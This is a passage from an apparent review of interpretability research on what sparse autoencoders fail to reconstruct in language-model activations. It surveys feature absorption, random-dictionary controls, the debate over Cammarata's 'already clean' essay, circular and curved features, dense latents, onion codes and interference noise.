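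Absorption can add error when the strengths vary. Suppose the "dog" latent has absorbed the "pet" direction and adds both directions in equal amounts. If "dog" has strength 0.5 and "pet" has strength 1, the "pet" latent supplies the missing 0.5 and there is no error. But if "dog" has strength 1.5 and "pet" still has strength 1, the "dog" latent adds too much of the "pet" direction, and the SAE cannot subtract the excess because latent strengths are never negative. Even with the best latent strengths, the error has a squared length of 0.125, about 4% of the activation's 3.25.

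Shi and colleagues count absorption among the documented failures of dictionary methods. The temporary gaps that Peng and colleagues found in the latent for words beginning with "a" are probably an example. The gaps disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use more active latents, as the calculation would suggest, because saving one latent matters less when the limit is higher. Bal (2026) measured a related failure directly in a toy experiment, which Shi and colleagues describe. The experiment examined 22 features whose directions the dictionary had found with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. The matching latent never activated when its feature was present for 2 of these features in a well-trained dictionary and for up to 17 in a degraded one.

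A dictionary with absorption reconstructs activations perfectly with the wrong latents, so a small error is weak evidence that the latents are features. A large error is also weak evidence that features are missing, because even the correct dictionary can have one when L0 is too low for enough latents to be active at once.

### Frozen random dictionaries

Because reconstruction error is a poor guide, researchers also test whether the latents make sense to people or help to control the model. In automated interpretability, a language model describes a latent and then predicts from the description where the latent will fire. Korznikov and colleagues (2026) checked several tests of this kind with dictionaries whose directions stay at, or close to, their random starting values. Shi and colleagues report that a frozen random dictionary scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90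 for a fully trained one. The two also scored similarly when a single latent had to identify a concept, and on RAVEL, which tests whether editing latents changes one property of the model's output as intended.

The interpretability result is less surprising given that freezing the decoder still leaves the encoder free to learn, and the encoder decides when a latent fires. A latent whose decoder column points in a random direction could still fire only on French text and receive a perfect description. The test would then show that the activation contains information about French, which was not in doubt, but not that the network represents French along that column.

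Despite the results of these controls, trained dictionaries outperform random ones on at least one test. Makelov and colleagues (2025) used sentences in which the model must work out which of two named people receives something, and tested whether changing a few latents could switch the model's answer as intended. A dictionary with a frozen random decoder did much worse than trained dictionaries. Shi and colleagues conclude that the results with random dictionaries count against particular tests rather than against dictionary learning in general. Automated interpretability scores are also noisy, so a gap of 0.03 between two individual dictionaries means little.

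A correct dictionary does not always do well on tests that might reveal wrong features. In Chanin's audit, a synthetic dictionary with exactly the right strengths ranked below 11 of 35 trained dictionaries on scores meant to show whether latents separate one concept from another. These problems with the tests make it hard to say how much of the error in a real SAE comes from wrong features.

### The claim that networks are already clean

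All these problems concern how well an SAE separates overlapping features. Nick Cammarata, who works at the AI startup Goodfire, argues in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that in most cases there is nothing to separate. He argues that the field misread the original evidence for superposition, some of which he had helped to produce.

One neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The combination seemed arbitrary, and the usual explanation was superposition. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of the debate.

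Cammarata also revisited a circuit that he and Olah had found in 2019. A car feature appeared to spread into several unrelated dog neurons, and they had thought the network was storing it there for later neurons to read out. Cammarata now reports that nothing reads that combination, and he knows of no other published example.

Cammarata's most direct evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost no neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret. He kept the model's size and training data the same but added newer architectural changes designed to help deep layers learn. He then found 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and the small ones did not mix unrelated concepts. Their neurons were coarser, with one for cars where a larger network had several for different kinds of car. Superposition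 predicts the opposite, because the pressure to store unrelated things together should be greatest in the smallest networks.

He proposes that the remaining mixtures arise through a gradual process called recursive generalization. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might call it arbitrary, although each step was reasonable. He believes language models are similar, and estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function.

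Cammarata describes an SAE as a second model that approximates what the network would look like if it were untangled. If the network was never tangled, the reconstruction error is just the difference between the two models, and there is no particular reason to look for hidden features in it. Describing a layer by its neurons leaves no such error, because the output of the neurons is exactly the sum of their individual contributions (plus a fixed offset in some models). The only unexplained part would be the neurons that nobody can describe.

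### Replies to Cammarata

Reactions to the essay were mixed. The news summary, which draws on MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture of interpretability. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works, and thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic view of the field. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

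Other work has since supported part of his case. The essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), describes neurons as sparse and predictable units. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts the Goodfire findings rest on, and whether they would hold for gibberish, jailbreaks or patterns that a model must learn from the prompt. An explanation that works only on familiar text may not help much in predicting new behavior. Cammarata also notes that the share of neurons with one job depends on how many weak activations are counted. This matters for any comparison with SAEs, because FVU covers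 the whole activation, and a description that fits only a neuron's strong responses also leaves some of it unexplained.

Describing a model by its neurons also takes a long list. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number goes from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. An SAE describes one layer briefly but leaves an error. Using neurons avoids that error, but the description then includes thousands of them, which is too many to be brief even if each has a clear label.

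The objection most relevant to dark matter is that what holds for neurons may not hold for the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects MLP neurons, which form a block in each transformer layer, to be largely free of superposition, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. But she expects something like it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater. GPT-2, for example, has 36,864 neurons (12 layers of 3,072) that all write to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so their output directions would have to overlap even if each neuron had exactly one job.

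Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) made a similar point in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, two months before the essay. They accept that neurons are polysemantic, but argue that even a perfect set of features would have to communicate through this narrow channel. Cammarata could therefore be right about neurons even if SAEs trained on the residual stream still have real superposition to resolve. His argument would then explain the error of dictionaries trained on neurons, but not the error in the residual stream, where most measurements of dark matter have been made.

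## The view that the error holds features of other shapes

Besides superposition in the residual stream, an SAE can also have difficulty with features that don't fit its assumptions. A feature may fill a plane or a curve instead of lying along a single direction, it may be active on most tokens, or the length of a vector may carry its own meaning. People often call all of these "nonlinear features", but they would affect the reconstruction error in different ways.

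### A circle can be linear

Olah's two tests for a linear representation, addition and scaling, do not require a feature to have only one dimension.

Suppose that a network represents the day of the week as an angle θ in a plane perpendicular to all its other features. If the day is present with intensity r, it contributes

r (cos θ, sin θ)

Doubling r doubles the vector without changing the day, so the circle passes the scaling test. It also passes the addition test, because the other features add their vectors outside the plane. Each day has its own ray from the origin, and a probe for "Tuesday" works along Tuesday's ray as it would for a one-dimensional feature. But none of the circle's infinitely many rays is special.

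Two ordinary features, one for each axis of the plane, could also describe the circle, but they would always occur together, and neither would mean anything alone. In Anthropic's July 2024 updates, Olah suggests that the circle is the more natural description if the representation is continuous, for example if the network puts midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday.

### A definition of features that do not split

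Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, make this idea precise. (Joshua Engels and Max Tegmark, two of the authors, later worked on the dark matter paper.) They define a feature of d dimensions as a function that gives a vector of d numbers for every input on which the feature is active. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits this vector into two parts, a and b, that meet at least one of two conditions:

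- Separable: a and b are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a) p(b).
- Mixture: p(a, b) = w p₁(a) δ(b) + (1 − w) p₂(a, b), where w is between 0 and 1, δ(b) puts all the probability at b = 0, and the two terms never overlap.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift makes it separable or a mixture. The latitude and longitude of a place form a separable feature. A dog's breed, with a separate direction for each breed, is a mixture, because a dog of one breed has a zero for all the others.

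A continuous circle is irreducible. Its coordinates depend on each other, since sin θ must be 0 when cos θ = 1 and must be 1 or −1 when cos θ = 0, and rotating the circle does not remove this dependence. It is also not a mixture, because a straight line crosses a circle at no more than two points, and two points have zero probability when the angle varies continuously. But if there are only seven isolated points on the circle, one for each day of the week, a line through two of them contains 2/7 of the probability if the days are equally common, so under a strict reading the points are a mixture.

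Real activations rarely satisfy such definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two graded scores. One is the smallest mutual information between a and b across all rotations, which is zero for a separable feature. The other is the largest share of points that fits in a narrow band around a line.

### Circles for days and months

To search for irreducible features, Engels and colleagues grouped the latents of existing SAEs by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. They reconstructed activations from one group at a time and examined the result along its main axes of variation. In GPT-2 they found circles for the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the 20th century. These ranked 9th, 28th and 15th among 1,000 groups on a combination of the two scores. They also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B, an open language model.

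Some models can use these circles to calculate. Engels and colleagues gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of the 49 questions about days and 125 of the 144 about months, and Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also had the circles but got only 8 of the day questions and 10 of the month questions right, so a model can have the circles without being able to calculate with them.

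They then changed the day inside the model. They fitted a linear map from the five main components of the activation to the matching point on a circle. To turn Monday into Thursday, they moved the activation to Thursday's point and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all the prompts. In the early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about Thursday. It usually worked better than replacing only the five components, but the comparison is not quite even, because replacing the components left the rest of the activation unchanged, and other traces of Monday might remain there. When they moved the point to other places in the plane, Mistral's answer depended on the angle.

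The averaging also removes other representations of the day that the model might normally use. The experiment can therefore establish that the circle is sufficient for much of the calculation, but not that the model normally uses only the circle.

More importantly for dark matter, Engels and colleagues found the circles in SAE reconstructions, not in reconstruction errors. In layer 8 of Mistral, the plane from the SAE worked nearly as well for changing the day as one fitted directly to the activations (an average score difference of −2.01 against −2.58, where lower is better). When both planes were carried over from layer 8 to layer 6, the SAE's plane gave −2.32, while the directly fitted one had almost no effect. The dictionary had represented this circle well, but had split it across several features.

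Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable cases. They could not tell whether such features are rare, have more than two dimensions, are hard to interpret, or are hard to find with their method.

### Could ordinary features form the circle?

Twelve separate one-dimensional features can also produce a circle of months. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small autoencoders on lists of the words in passages of Wikipedia text. Each input had 10,000 entries, one per word, set to 1 if the word was present and 0 if it was absent. The network had to compress this input, in one case into 1,000 numbers. The true features are therefore known, and each is a yes-or-no property.

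January occurs with December and February more often than with August, so the twelve month words already form a circle in the raw data. The autoencoder's directions for the months formed the same circle. No two of these directions were perpendicular, yet a linear readout left only 2% of the month words' variance unexplained.

Overlap between features helps here, although the usual theory of superposition treats it as harmful. When "December" partly activates "Christmas", the activation is often correct. When a passage lists all twelve months, their effects on "Christmas" almost cancel. The network recovered "Beatles" very poorly when it was the only word in the input, but the surrounding words improved the result in 81% of the test passages that contained it. Compression produces this arrangement. When the network had enough dimensions, the months became nearly perpendicular and the circle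 disappeared.

Prieto and colleagues therefore distinguish presence-coding features, which record whether something is there, from value-coding features, which record a quantity such as an angle or a coordinate. Value-coding features can form circles and maps even when the inputs are uncorrelated. In one experiment, a network learned the relative positions of pairs of American cities, with each pair occurring only once. A linear readout of the network's coordinates correctly placed cities it had not been fitted on. Accuracy was 98% for the intact network, 93% when only the coordinates were kept, and 22% when they were removed. A useful test for telling the two kinds of feature apart is therefore whether the shape follows from which features occur together.

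By this test, the day and month circles in language models are ambiguous, because days and months occur together in the right pattern. The patching results do not distinguish between the two accounts, since both predict a plane that the model could calculate with. The best evidence for a continuous quantity comes from another experiment by Engels and colleagues, in which phrases such as "very early on Monday" lay slightly toward Sunday in layer 30 of Mistral, and "very late on Monday" slightly toward Tuesday. But this might also happen if a late hour on Monday weakly activated a separate "Tuesday" feature. Both accounts could be true if co-occurrence created the circle and the model then learned to calculate with it.

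The difference affects the reconstruction error. Twelve latents can represent the months exactly if they are twelve yes-or-no features, but if the network represents a continuous time of year, the dictionary must also represent the times in between.

### What a circle costs a dictionary

Suppose that activations are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, and that a dictionary has n evenly spaced latents in its plane. If only one latent can be active, the best choice is the nearest. For a point at an angle φ from this latent, the best strength is cos φ, and the squared error is sin² φ. The average over the whole circle is

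error = 1/2 − (n / 4π) sin(2π / n)

With 7 latents, the error is about 6.5% of the squared length. With 14, it is about 1.7%, and each further doubling divides it by about four.

If two latents can be active at the same time, the error is zero, because any point between two neighboring latents is a sum of the two with positive strengths, as long as they are less than 180 degrees apart. Three latents are therefore enough for the whole circle.

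| Latents on the circle | Error with one active | Error with two active | Average total strength with two active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29.3% | 0 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 18.2% | 0 | 1.27 |
| 7 | 6.5% | 0 | 1.07 |
| 14 | 1.7% | 0 | 1.02 |

The last column shows one reason an SAE might use more than three latents. The L1 penalty increases with total strength, which falls toward 1 as the latents move closer together. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (multidimensional features, usually curved), trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on this kind of circle. As the number of latents rose from 4 to 8 to 24, each latent covered a shorter arc of the circle, and the loss kept falling slightly.

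But when the points also varied in their distance from the center, between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs stopped dividing the shape early. This case may be more realistic, because GPT-2's day and month circles vary in radius and look more like cones. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether common curves take up latents that a larger dictionary could have used for rare features, and this result is relevant to that question.

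By the same calculation, a feature that fills d dimensions needs only d + 1 latents for an exact reconstruction, with at most d of them active at once. Curved features therefore require extra latents but need not leave a permanent error. They can still use up much of the budget when L0 is fixed. If 20 different circles were present on one token, they would take up 40 of the 60 active latents that a typical SAE allows, and the SAE might do better to approximate each circle with one latent and leave some error.

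### Counting characters on a curve

The most detailed study of a curved feature in a large model concerns line breaks. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models, determines when to start a new line in text of fixed width. The model receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to compute how many characters the current line contains and whether the next word will fit.

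The average activations for each character count from 1 to 150 lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions held 95% of their variance. Removing these dimensions greatly changed the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. In a prompt whose last line had 42 characters, moving the activation along the curve to the position for another count could change whether the model broke the line.

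Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why the model represents the count on a curve, even though a linear probe, which reads a single direction, could predict it very well (R² of 0.985). First, placing 150 counts along a straight line would put neighboring counts very close together or require very long vectors for the largest ones, while a curve can separate the counts with vectors of similar length. Second, a curve allows the model to compare two quantities by rotation. One attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, rotates the curve for the current count so that it lines up, at a small offset, with a similar curve for the line width. The match is then strongest when the line of text is almost full.

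The dictionary, a crosscoder (a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once), represented this curve with ten of its ten million latents. Each responded to its own range of character counts, such as 35 to 55. At most counts, about two were active, as in the circle calculation. Together, the ten latents closely followed the average curve, apart from slight kinks near their directions. Gurnee and colleagues compared averages over many tokens, so the errors on individual tokens could be larger.

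The dictionary mainly loses simplicity here. A description in terms of latents has many pieces and interactions, while a geometric one has a few rotations, a difference Gurnee and colleagues call a "complexity tax". T-Tech's follow-up, *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, found a similar pattern in open models. SAE latents again peaked at particular positions in the line, and automatically written labels often missed their role in counting. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* reports that in a small transformer trained to predict line breaks, the curve appeared together with accurate predictions. Removing the curve's subspace did no harm early in training but became increasingly harmful as the curve took shape.

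### How five SAE designs cover the curves in Llama

The counting curve could be an unusually tidy case. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied a wider range of shapes in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using nine concepts that included temperature, age, color, days, years and the formality of a text. Colors lay on a bowl-shaped surface and years on a helix. Moving an activation gradually from one part of a shape to another changed the model's output smoothly, for example from cold to hot.

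They distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent such a shape:

- Capture: a small fixed group of latents, no larger than the number of dimensions the shape occupies, reconstructs all of it.
- Shattering: different latents cover different regions, with almost no overlap.
- Dilution: many redundant latents cover overlapping regions, and no small group accounts for the whole.

In a synthetic test with 48 known shapes, SAEs captured the shapes best when about four latents could be active. With fewer, the SAEs shattered the shapes, and with more they diluted them.

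The researchers trained SAEs of five designs on Llama, including L1, TopK and JumpReLU, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and analyzed those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each shape, they picked the most useful latents one by one and measured how well the group reconstructed the shape. On average, the SAEs diluted the shapes, since the reconstruction kept improving well after the group had more latents than the shape had dimensions. For calendar years, most SAEs learned some latents that fired on years with the same final digit and others that carried information about the decade.

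Bhalla and colleagues point out that an SAE that reconstructs activations well must preserve their geometry, even if it divides that geometry up awkwardly. The SAEs also agreed much more on the shapes than on the individual latents. This is evidence against the idea that known curves make up most of the error. However, people had chosen the nine concepts in advance and could see them in the activations. SAEs could be worse at representing shapes that nobody has thought to look for.

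The results also suggest why Engels and colleagues found so few multidimensional features. Bhalla and colleagues found that measures based on which latents fire together could sort the latents for colors, days and temperature into the right groups, but the cosine similarity of the decoder directions could not. Using a method based on which latents fire together, they also found a shape that nobody had described before, representing the degree of measurement error in scientific text. Dictionaries built for such shapes from the start might make this kind of search unnecessary.

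### Components that are active on most tokens

A feature with a single direction can also cause trouble if it is almost always present. Many SAEs have dense latents, which fire on 10% to 50% of tokens. These latents arise mostly from the activations themselves, although some researchers considered them an artifact of training and tried to remove them. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested the cause on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. They removed the subspace spanned by one SAE's dense latents from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. It learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, the new SAE still learned dense ones.

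Dense latents often come in pairs that point in opposite directions. If strengths can't be negative, an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be either positive or negative. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) attributes these pairs to minimizing the SAE's loss, and notes that they disappear in SAEs that allow negative strengths. The pairing also fits the observation that dense latents never fire on more than half of the tokens.

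Some of these latents have a clear role. Sun and colleagues found latents for the position in a sentence or paragraph, for whether a word carries its own meaning (as nouns and verbs do), and for the first letter of the next token. One pair tracked the model's uncertainty about its next prediction. Other pairs seemed to change their meaning from text to text. One distinguished facts about casinos from the search for a buyer in one document, and healthcare from a press conference in another. When Sun and colleagues used such pairs to steer the model's writing, a language model judge could match the result to examples from the same text at least 95% of the time. With examples from other texts, it found most results unclear. If the meaning of these pairs does depend on the text, no fixed label for them would be correct.

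More than half of the dense latents remain unexplained. Sun and colleagues suspect that some are noisy combinations of sparse features. Others may span the right subspace without pointing along the model's own directions, since this can reconstruct the activations equally well. Delisle and Tan prove an extreme version of this. When all activations lie along one direction v, infinitely many TopK dictionaries reconstruct them perfectly, including some in which no latent points along v. For example, two latents can lie 60 degrees from v on opposite sides, so that their components perpendicular to v cancel. The error is zero while both are active, but removing one leaves an error as long as the activation.

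Dense components also use up the sparsity budget. The 21 dense latents for first letters were 20% of all the dense latents in the layer, so there were about 105 in total. If each fires on at least 10% of tokens, more than ten are active on an average token, which leaves fewer active latents to represent anything else.

Weak dense components could be a bigger problem, because an SAE might not represent them at all. Suppose that 300 independent directions are slightly active on every token and together hold 15% of the variance. Reconstructing them all would take about 300 active latents, and an SAE with an L0 of 60 would do better to use its latents for stronger features. A larger dictionary would hardly help, because covering 300 independent dimensions one small region at a time would take an astronomical number of latents. Unlike a circle, such components would therefore leave an error at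 any realistic dictionary size. The retraining experiment cannot show whether they exist, because it starts from directions that an SAE has already learned.

### Codes in which length carries meaning

Circles and dense components still pass Olah's two tests. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) report a clear exception in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They trained recurrent networks to repeat sequences of up to nine random tokens drawn from a set of 30. These networks read tokens one at a time and store all they retain in a single vector.

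The smallest networks, with vectors of 48 or 64 numbers, used the same direction for a token wherever it occurred and represented its position by its size. In simplified form, the sequence A, B, C might be

1 × A + 0.1 × B + 0.01 × C

where A, B and C are the vectors for the three tokens. The network reads out A because it is by far the largest, subtracts it, and then reads out B in the same way. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network can reach each layer only after peeling off the one above it. The vectors still add, but the code fails the scaling test. Multiplying A by 0.1 doesn't make it a weaker A in first place. It makes it an A in second place.

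One test of this account was to replace one token in the network's memory with another. Edits based on a separate subspace for each position never worked in the smallest networks, while edits to the vector at the right scale worked in 83% to 87% of cases. Without the learned scaling, the success rate for the networks with 64 numbers was 21%. Probes that read the whole sequence at once also failed, even nonlinear ones, but a probe that removed one token at a time was almost perfect. The network with 1,024 numbers did have a separate subspace for every position, and the scaled edits worked there too, so their success alone does not prove an onion code. The failure of the linear methods in the small networks is stronger evidence.

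An onion code would add little to the fraction of variance unexplained, even where the SAE missed an essential part of it. Suppose that A, B and C are perpendicular and of length 1, and that an SAE has a latent for each. With three active latents, it reconstructs the vector A + 0.1B + 0.01C exactly, although someone who read the latents' strengths as intensities would misunderstand them. With only two, it drops C and loses the third token, but the squared error is only 0.0001 out of a squared length of 1.0101, or about 0.01%.

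Nobody knows whether large language models use anything similar. Csordás and colleagues did not test transformers, and a sequence stored in an onion can only be read in a fixed order, which limits its use. They think larger models might still have a reason to learn such codes, because these models have to fit a huge number of features into a comparatively narrow residual stream.

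## The view that the error is noise

The explanations so far treat the error as something the SAE lost or distorted. But part of an activation might represent nothing, and an SAE that left it out would then have made no mistake. This cannot be noise in the sense of random fluctuation, like the hiss of a microphone, because a transformer that reads the same text twice computes the same activations (apart from rounding). People who call the error noise could mean one of three other things:

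- Structureless: the error has no pattern that a dictionary, or any other model of the activations, could learn.
- Unused: later layers would produce the same output without it.
- By-product: it is a side effect of useful computation and has no meaning of its own.

These claims are largely independent. A well-compressed file looks structureless, but changing one bit can ruin it. A refrigerator's hum has a very regular pattern even though it is a by-product.

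The claims that the error is structureless, that it is unused, and that it is a by-product need different evidence. Failed attempts to predict or compress the error would suggest that it is structureless, although a better method might still find a pattern. To test whether the network uses the error, researchers can remove or alter it and see whether the output changes. To show that it is a by-product, they have to trace where it comes from and, ideally, show that the network would predict text at least as well without it.

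### SAEs trained on Gaussian noise

The main argument that some of the error is structureless comes from how it shrinks as dictionaries grow. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs with up to 16 million latents on GPT-2 and GPT-4. They fitted the formula

error = a · n^b + c

where n is the number of latents and b is negative. It fit much better with the constant c than without it. This surprised them, because a large enough dictionary can place a latent arbitrarily close to every activation and so bring the error to zero. They suggested that activations contain a range of components, some less structured than others, and that SAEs improve more slowly on the less structured ones.

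To test the extreme case of pure noise, Gao and colleagues trained SAEs with k = 32 on random Gaussian vectors with 768 entries, the same length as GPT-2's activations. The exponent b was about −0.04, compared with about −0.26 for GPT-2, so doubling the dictionary reduces the error by less than 3% for the Gaussian vectors and by about 16% for GPT-2.

Gaussian data are hard for a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct because they have no preferred directions for a dictionary to learn. In 768 dimensions, the best match among 32,768 random directions accounts for only about 2.2% of a random vector's squared length. With 65,536 directions, this rises to about 2.4%.

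A mixture of structure and noise could explain the constant. Suppose that an SAE leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, with 20 percentage points from structured components and 10 from noise, and that each part shrinks at the measured rate. After ten doublings of the dictionary, the structured part would fall to 3.3 points and the noise to 7.6. The total would be about 11%, most of it noise, and the error would seem to level off on a graph.

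But meaningful information could have the same effect. The weak dense components discussed in the previous section would look exactly Gaussian if each independently followed a bell curve, even though each value would still carry information. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish these components from noise.

SAEs can also leave large errors when the data consist entirely of learnable features. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Korznikov and colleagues (2026) that used synthetic data built from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. Two common SAE designs, each with 3,200 latents and the right sparsity, explained only about 67% of the variance, and their dictionaries closely matched 3 of the directions.

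Finally, the constant depends on the SAE's settings. In the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted for GPT-4, it works out to about 20% of the variance with 32 active latents and 18% with 128. The amount of noise in an activation should not depend on these settings, although an SAE with more active latents could use some of them to fit the noise.

### How overlapping features leave meaningless traces

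The claim that the error is a by-product starts from the interference between features in superposition. A layer that reads these features can write the results of the interference into the next activation.

Suppose that five features, A to E, share a plane, with their directions 72 degrees apart. If only A is present, with strength 1, reading the activation along each direction gives 1 for A, 0.31 for its neighbors B and E, and −0.81 for C and D. The next layer sets the negative readings to zero and writes the others along new, perpendicular directions A′ to E′. The result is

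A′ + 0.31B′ + 0.31E′

The last two terms account for 16% of the squared length, even though neither B nor E is present. The layer could remove these traces by ignoring readings up to 0.31, but it would miss A whenever A was that weak. A network may perform better if it allows some interference.

If A always left the same traces, an SAE could learn A′ + 0.31B′ + 0.31E′ as a single direction and reconstruct it perfectly. But the traces change when features occur together. If A and B are both present, the readings for C and E become negative, and the layer writes 1.31A′ + 1.31B′ with no traces of C′ or E′. An SAE that had learned the directions for A alone and B alone would then leave about 5% of the squared length unexplained. An extra latent for the pair would fix this, but there are far too many combinations of features for a dictionary to have a latent for each.

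With many features, the interference looks random. *The Ball and the Box* (2026), a theoretical paper on computation in superposition, considers features with random directions. If K of them are active with strength 1 in a space of m dimensions, the reading for an absent feature has mean zero and variance K/m. With 60 active features, the standard deviation is 0.28 in GPT-2's 768 dimensions and 0.09 in Llama-3.1-70B's 8,192. If there were a million features and a layer counted any feature with a reading above 0.5 as present, it would wrongly detect about 37,000 features in GPT-2's space and almost none in Llama's. The paper proves that such readings become reliable, as the numbers grow, when m is slightly more than 8K ln N, where N is the total number of features. In this example, that is about 6,600 dimensions.

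### Interference over many layers

A layer that reads interference from the previous one can add its own, so the interference could grow with depth. Theorists who tried to design such networks by hand ran into this problem, and *Circuits in Superposition 2* corrects an earlier construction in which the errors grew too much over several layers. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, alternate computing layers with error-correcting layers. The correcting layers round slightly wrong readings back toward 0 or 1, which keeps the interference bounded at any polynomial depth, provided that few features are active at once. Some interference remains between corrections, and an SAE trained at one of those points could leave that interference in its reconstruction error.

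Interference can sometimes be avoided. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) describes networks that combine pairs of yes-or-no features exactly, so no error accumulates. But this is practical only when very few features are active. According to Shi and colleagues, allowing k active features multiplies the required size by a factor that grows roughly as k · 2^k, which is about 7 × 10^19 for k = 60. *Block structured computation in superposition* offers another exact construction, partly because its author doubts that deep networks can tolerate any noise in intermediate layers. Small errors can grow greatly as they pass through a network, and results that hold only for very large networks may have little bearing on real ones.

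### Interference in trained networks

None of these constructions came from training, so the by-product claim also needs evidence from trained networks. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained a small network to pass 100 features through 20 dimensions and then recover them. Ideally, each feature would connect only to itself. But 100 directions of equal length in 20 dimensions must have a typical overlap of at least 0.2, so the network also has unwanted connections between different features. Olah and colleagues call these connections interference weights and describe them as "essentially noise", because they do not help the network and usually make its predictions worse.

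Comparing two networks trained from different random starting points helps to identify the unwanted connections. The useful connections were strong in both networks, while the strengths of the unwanted ones in one network were unrelated to their strengths in the other. Strength alone doesn't reliably distinguish the two kinds, because in a more realistic version of the model many unwanted connections were as strong as useful ones. Olah and colleagues present all of this as preliminary.

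Turner and colleagues then found interference weights in a one-layer transformer trained on ordinary text and code. When the current token is "IN", as it is near the end of "ACETYLCHOLINE", the strongest direct connection from that token to the output favors "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This connection does little damage because other parts of the network usually outweigh it. When they removed the 70% of connections that affected the output least, the model's loss rose by only about 0.01 nats. But about half of the connections they sampled were helpful on average, so the connections that remain are far from a short description of the model.

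SAEs themselves provide a more direct hint that the error is noise. In GPT-2, Gao and colleagues repeatedly found a latent that fires on the first token of a text, typically with a value of about 14.7. It also fired weakly on many later tokens for no reason they could identify, which they conjecture is interference. They also found that later tokens are harder to reconstruct, possibly because more features are active there. More active features would cause more interference, but would also give the dictionary more features to miss.

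This is good evidence that training leaves meaningless side effects in a network. However, both studies of interference weights measured connections rather than SAE errors, so they do not show how much of the reconstruction error these side effects account for. The minimum overlap between features also does not set a minimum for the error. Shi and colleagues point out that this overlap limits how well a linear readout can recover the features' strengths, while an SAE has a nonlinear encoder and only has to reconstruct the activation.

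### The objection that much of the error is predictable

Engels and colleagues found that a linear map of the activation can predict a considerable part of the error, which is the main objection to calling the error noise. The error is therefore not entirely structureless, but the part the map doesn't predict may still be noise.

Predictability is also consistent with the by-product claim. In the example with five features, anyone who knows which features are present can calculate the traces exactly, even though the traces mean nothing. However, neither finding a pattern nor failing to find one can refute the claim. Testing it requires experiments like those of Turner and colleagues, which measure whether removing a component makes the network's predictions better or worse.

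### Why noise is a problem for proofs

Even if the error were only noise, researchers could not ignore it when trying to prove something about the network. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to prove how accurately small transformers pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average. Running a model on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) inputs proves its exact accuracy, but this is infeasible for larger models.

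A shorter proof uses an explanation of how the model works. These models attend more to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to most. The proof must also cover everything the explanation leaves out, so it assumes that the unexplained parts take whatever values would lower accuracy the most. A proof based on part of the explanation guaranteed 95% accuracy with about four million times less computation than checking every input. Proofs that relied on the whole explanation were shorter still, but the best type guaranteed only about 70% accuracy on average.

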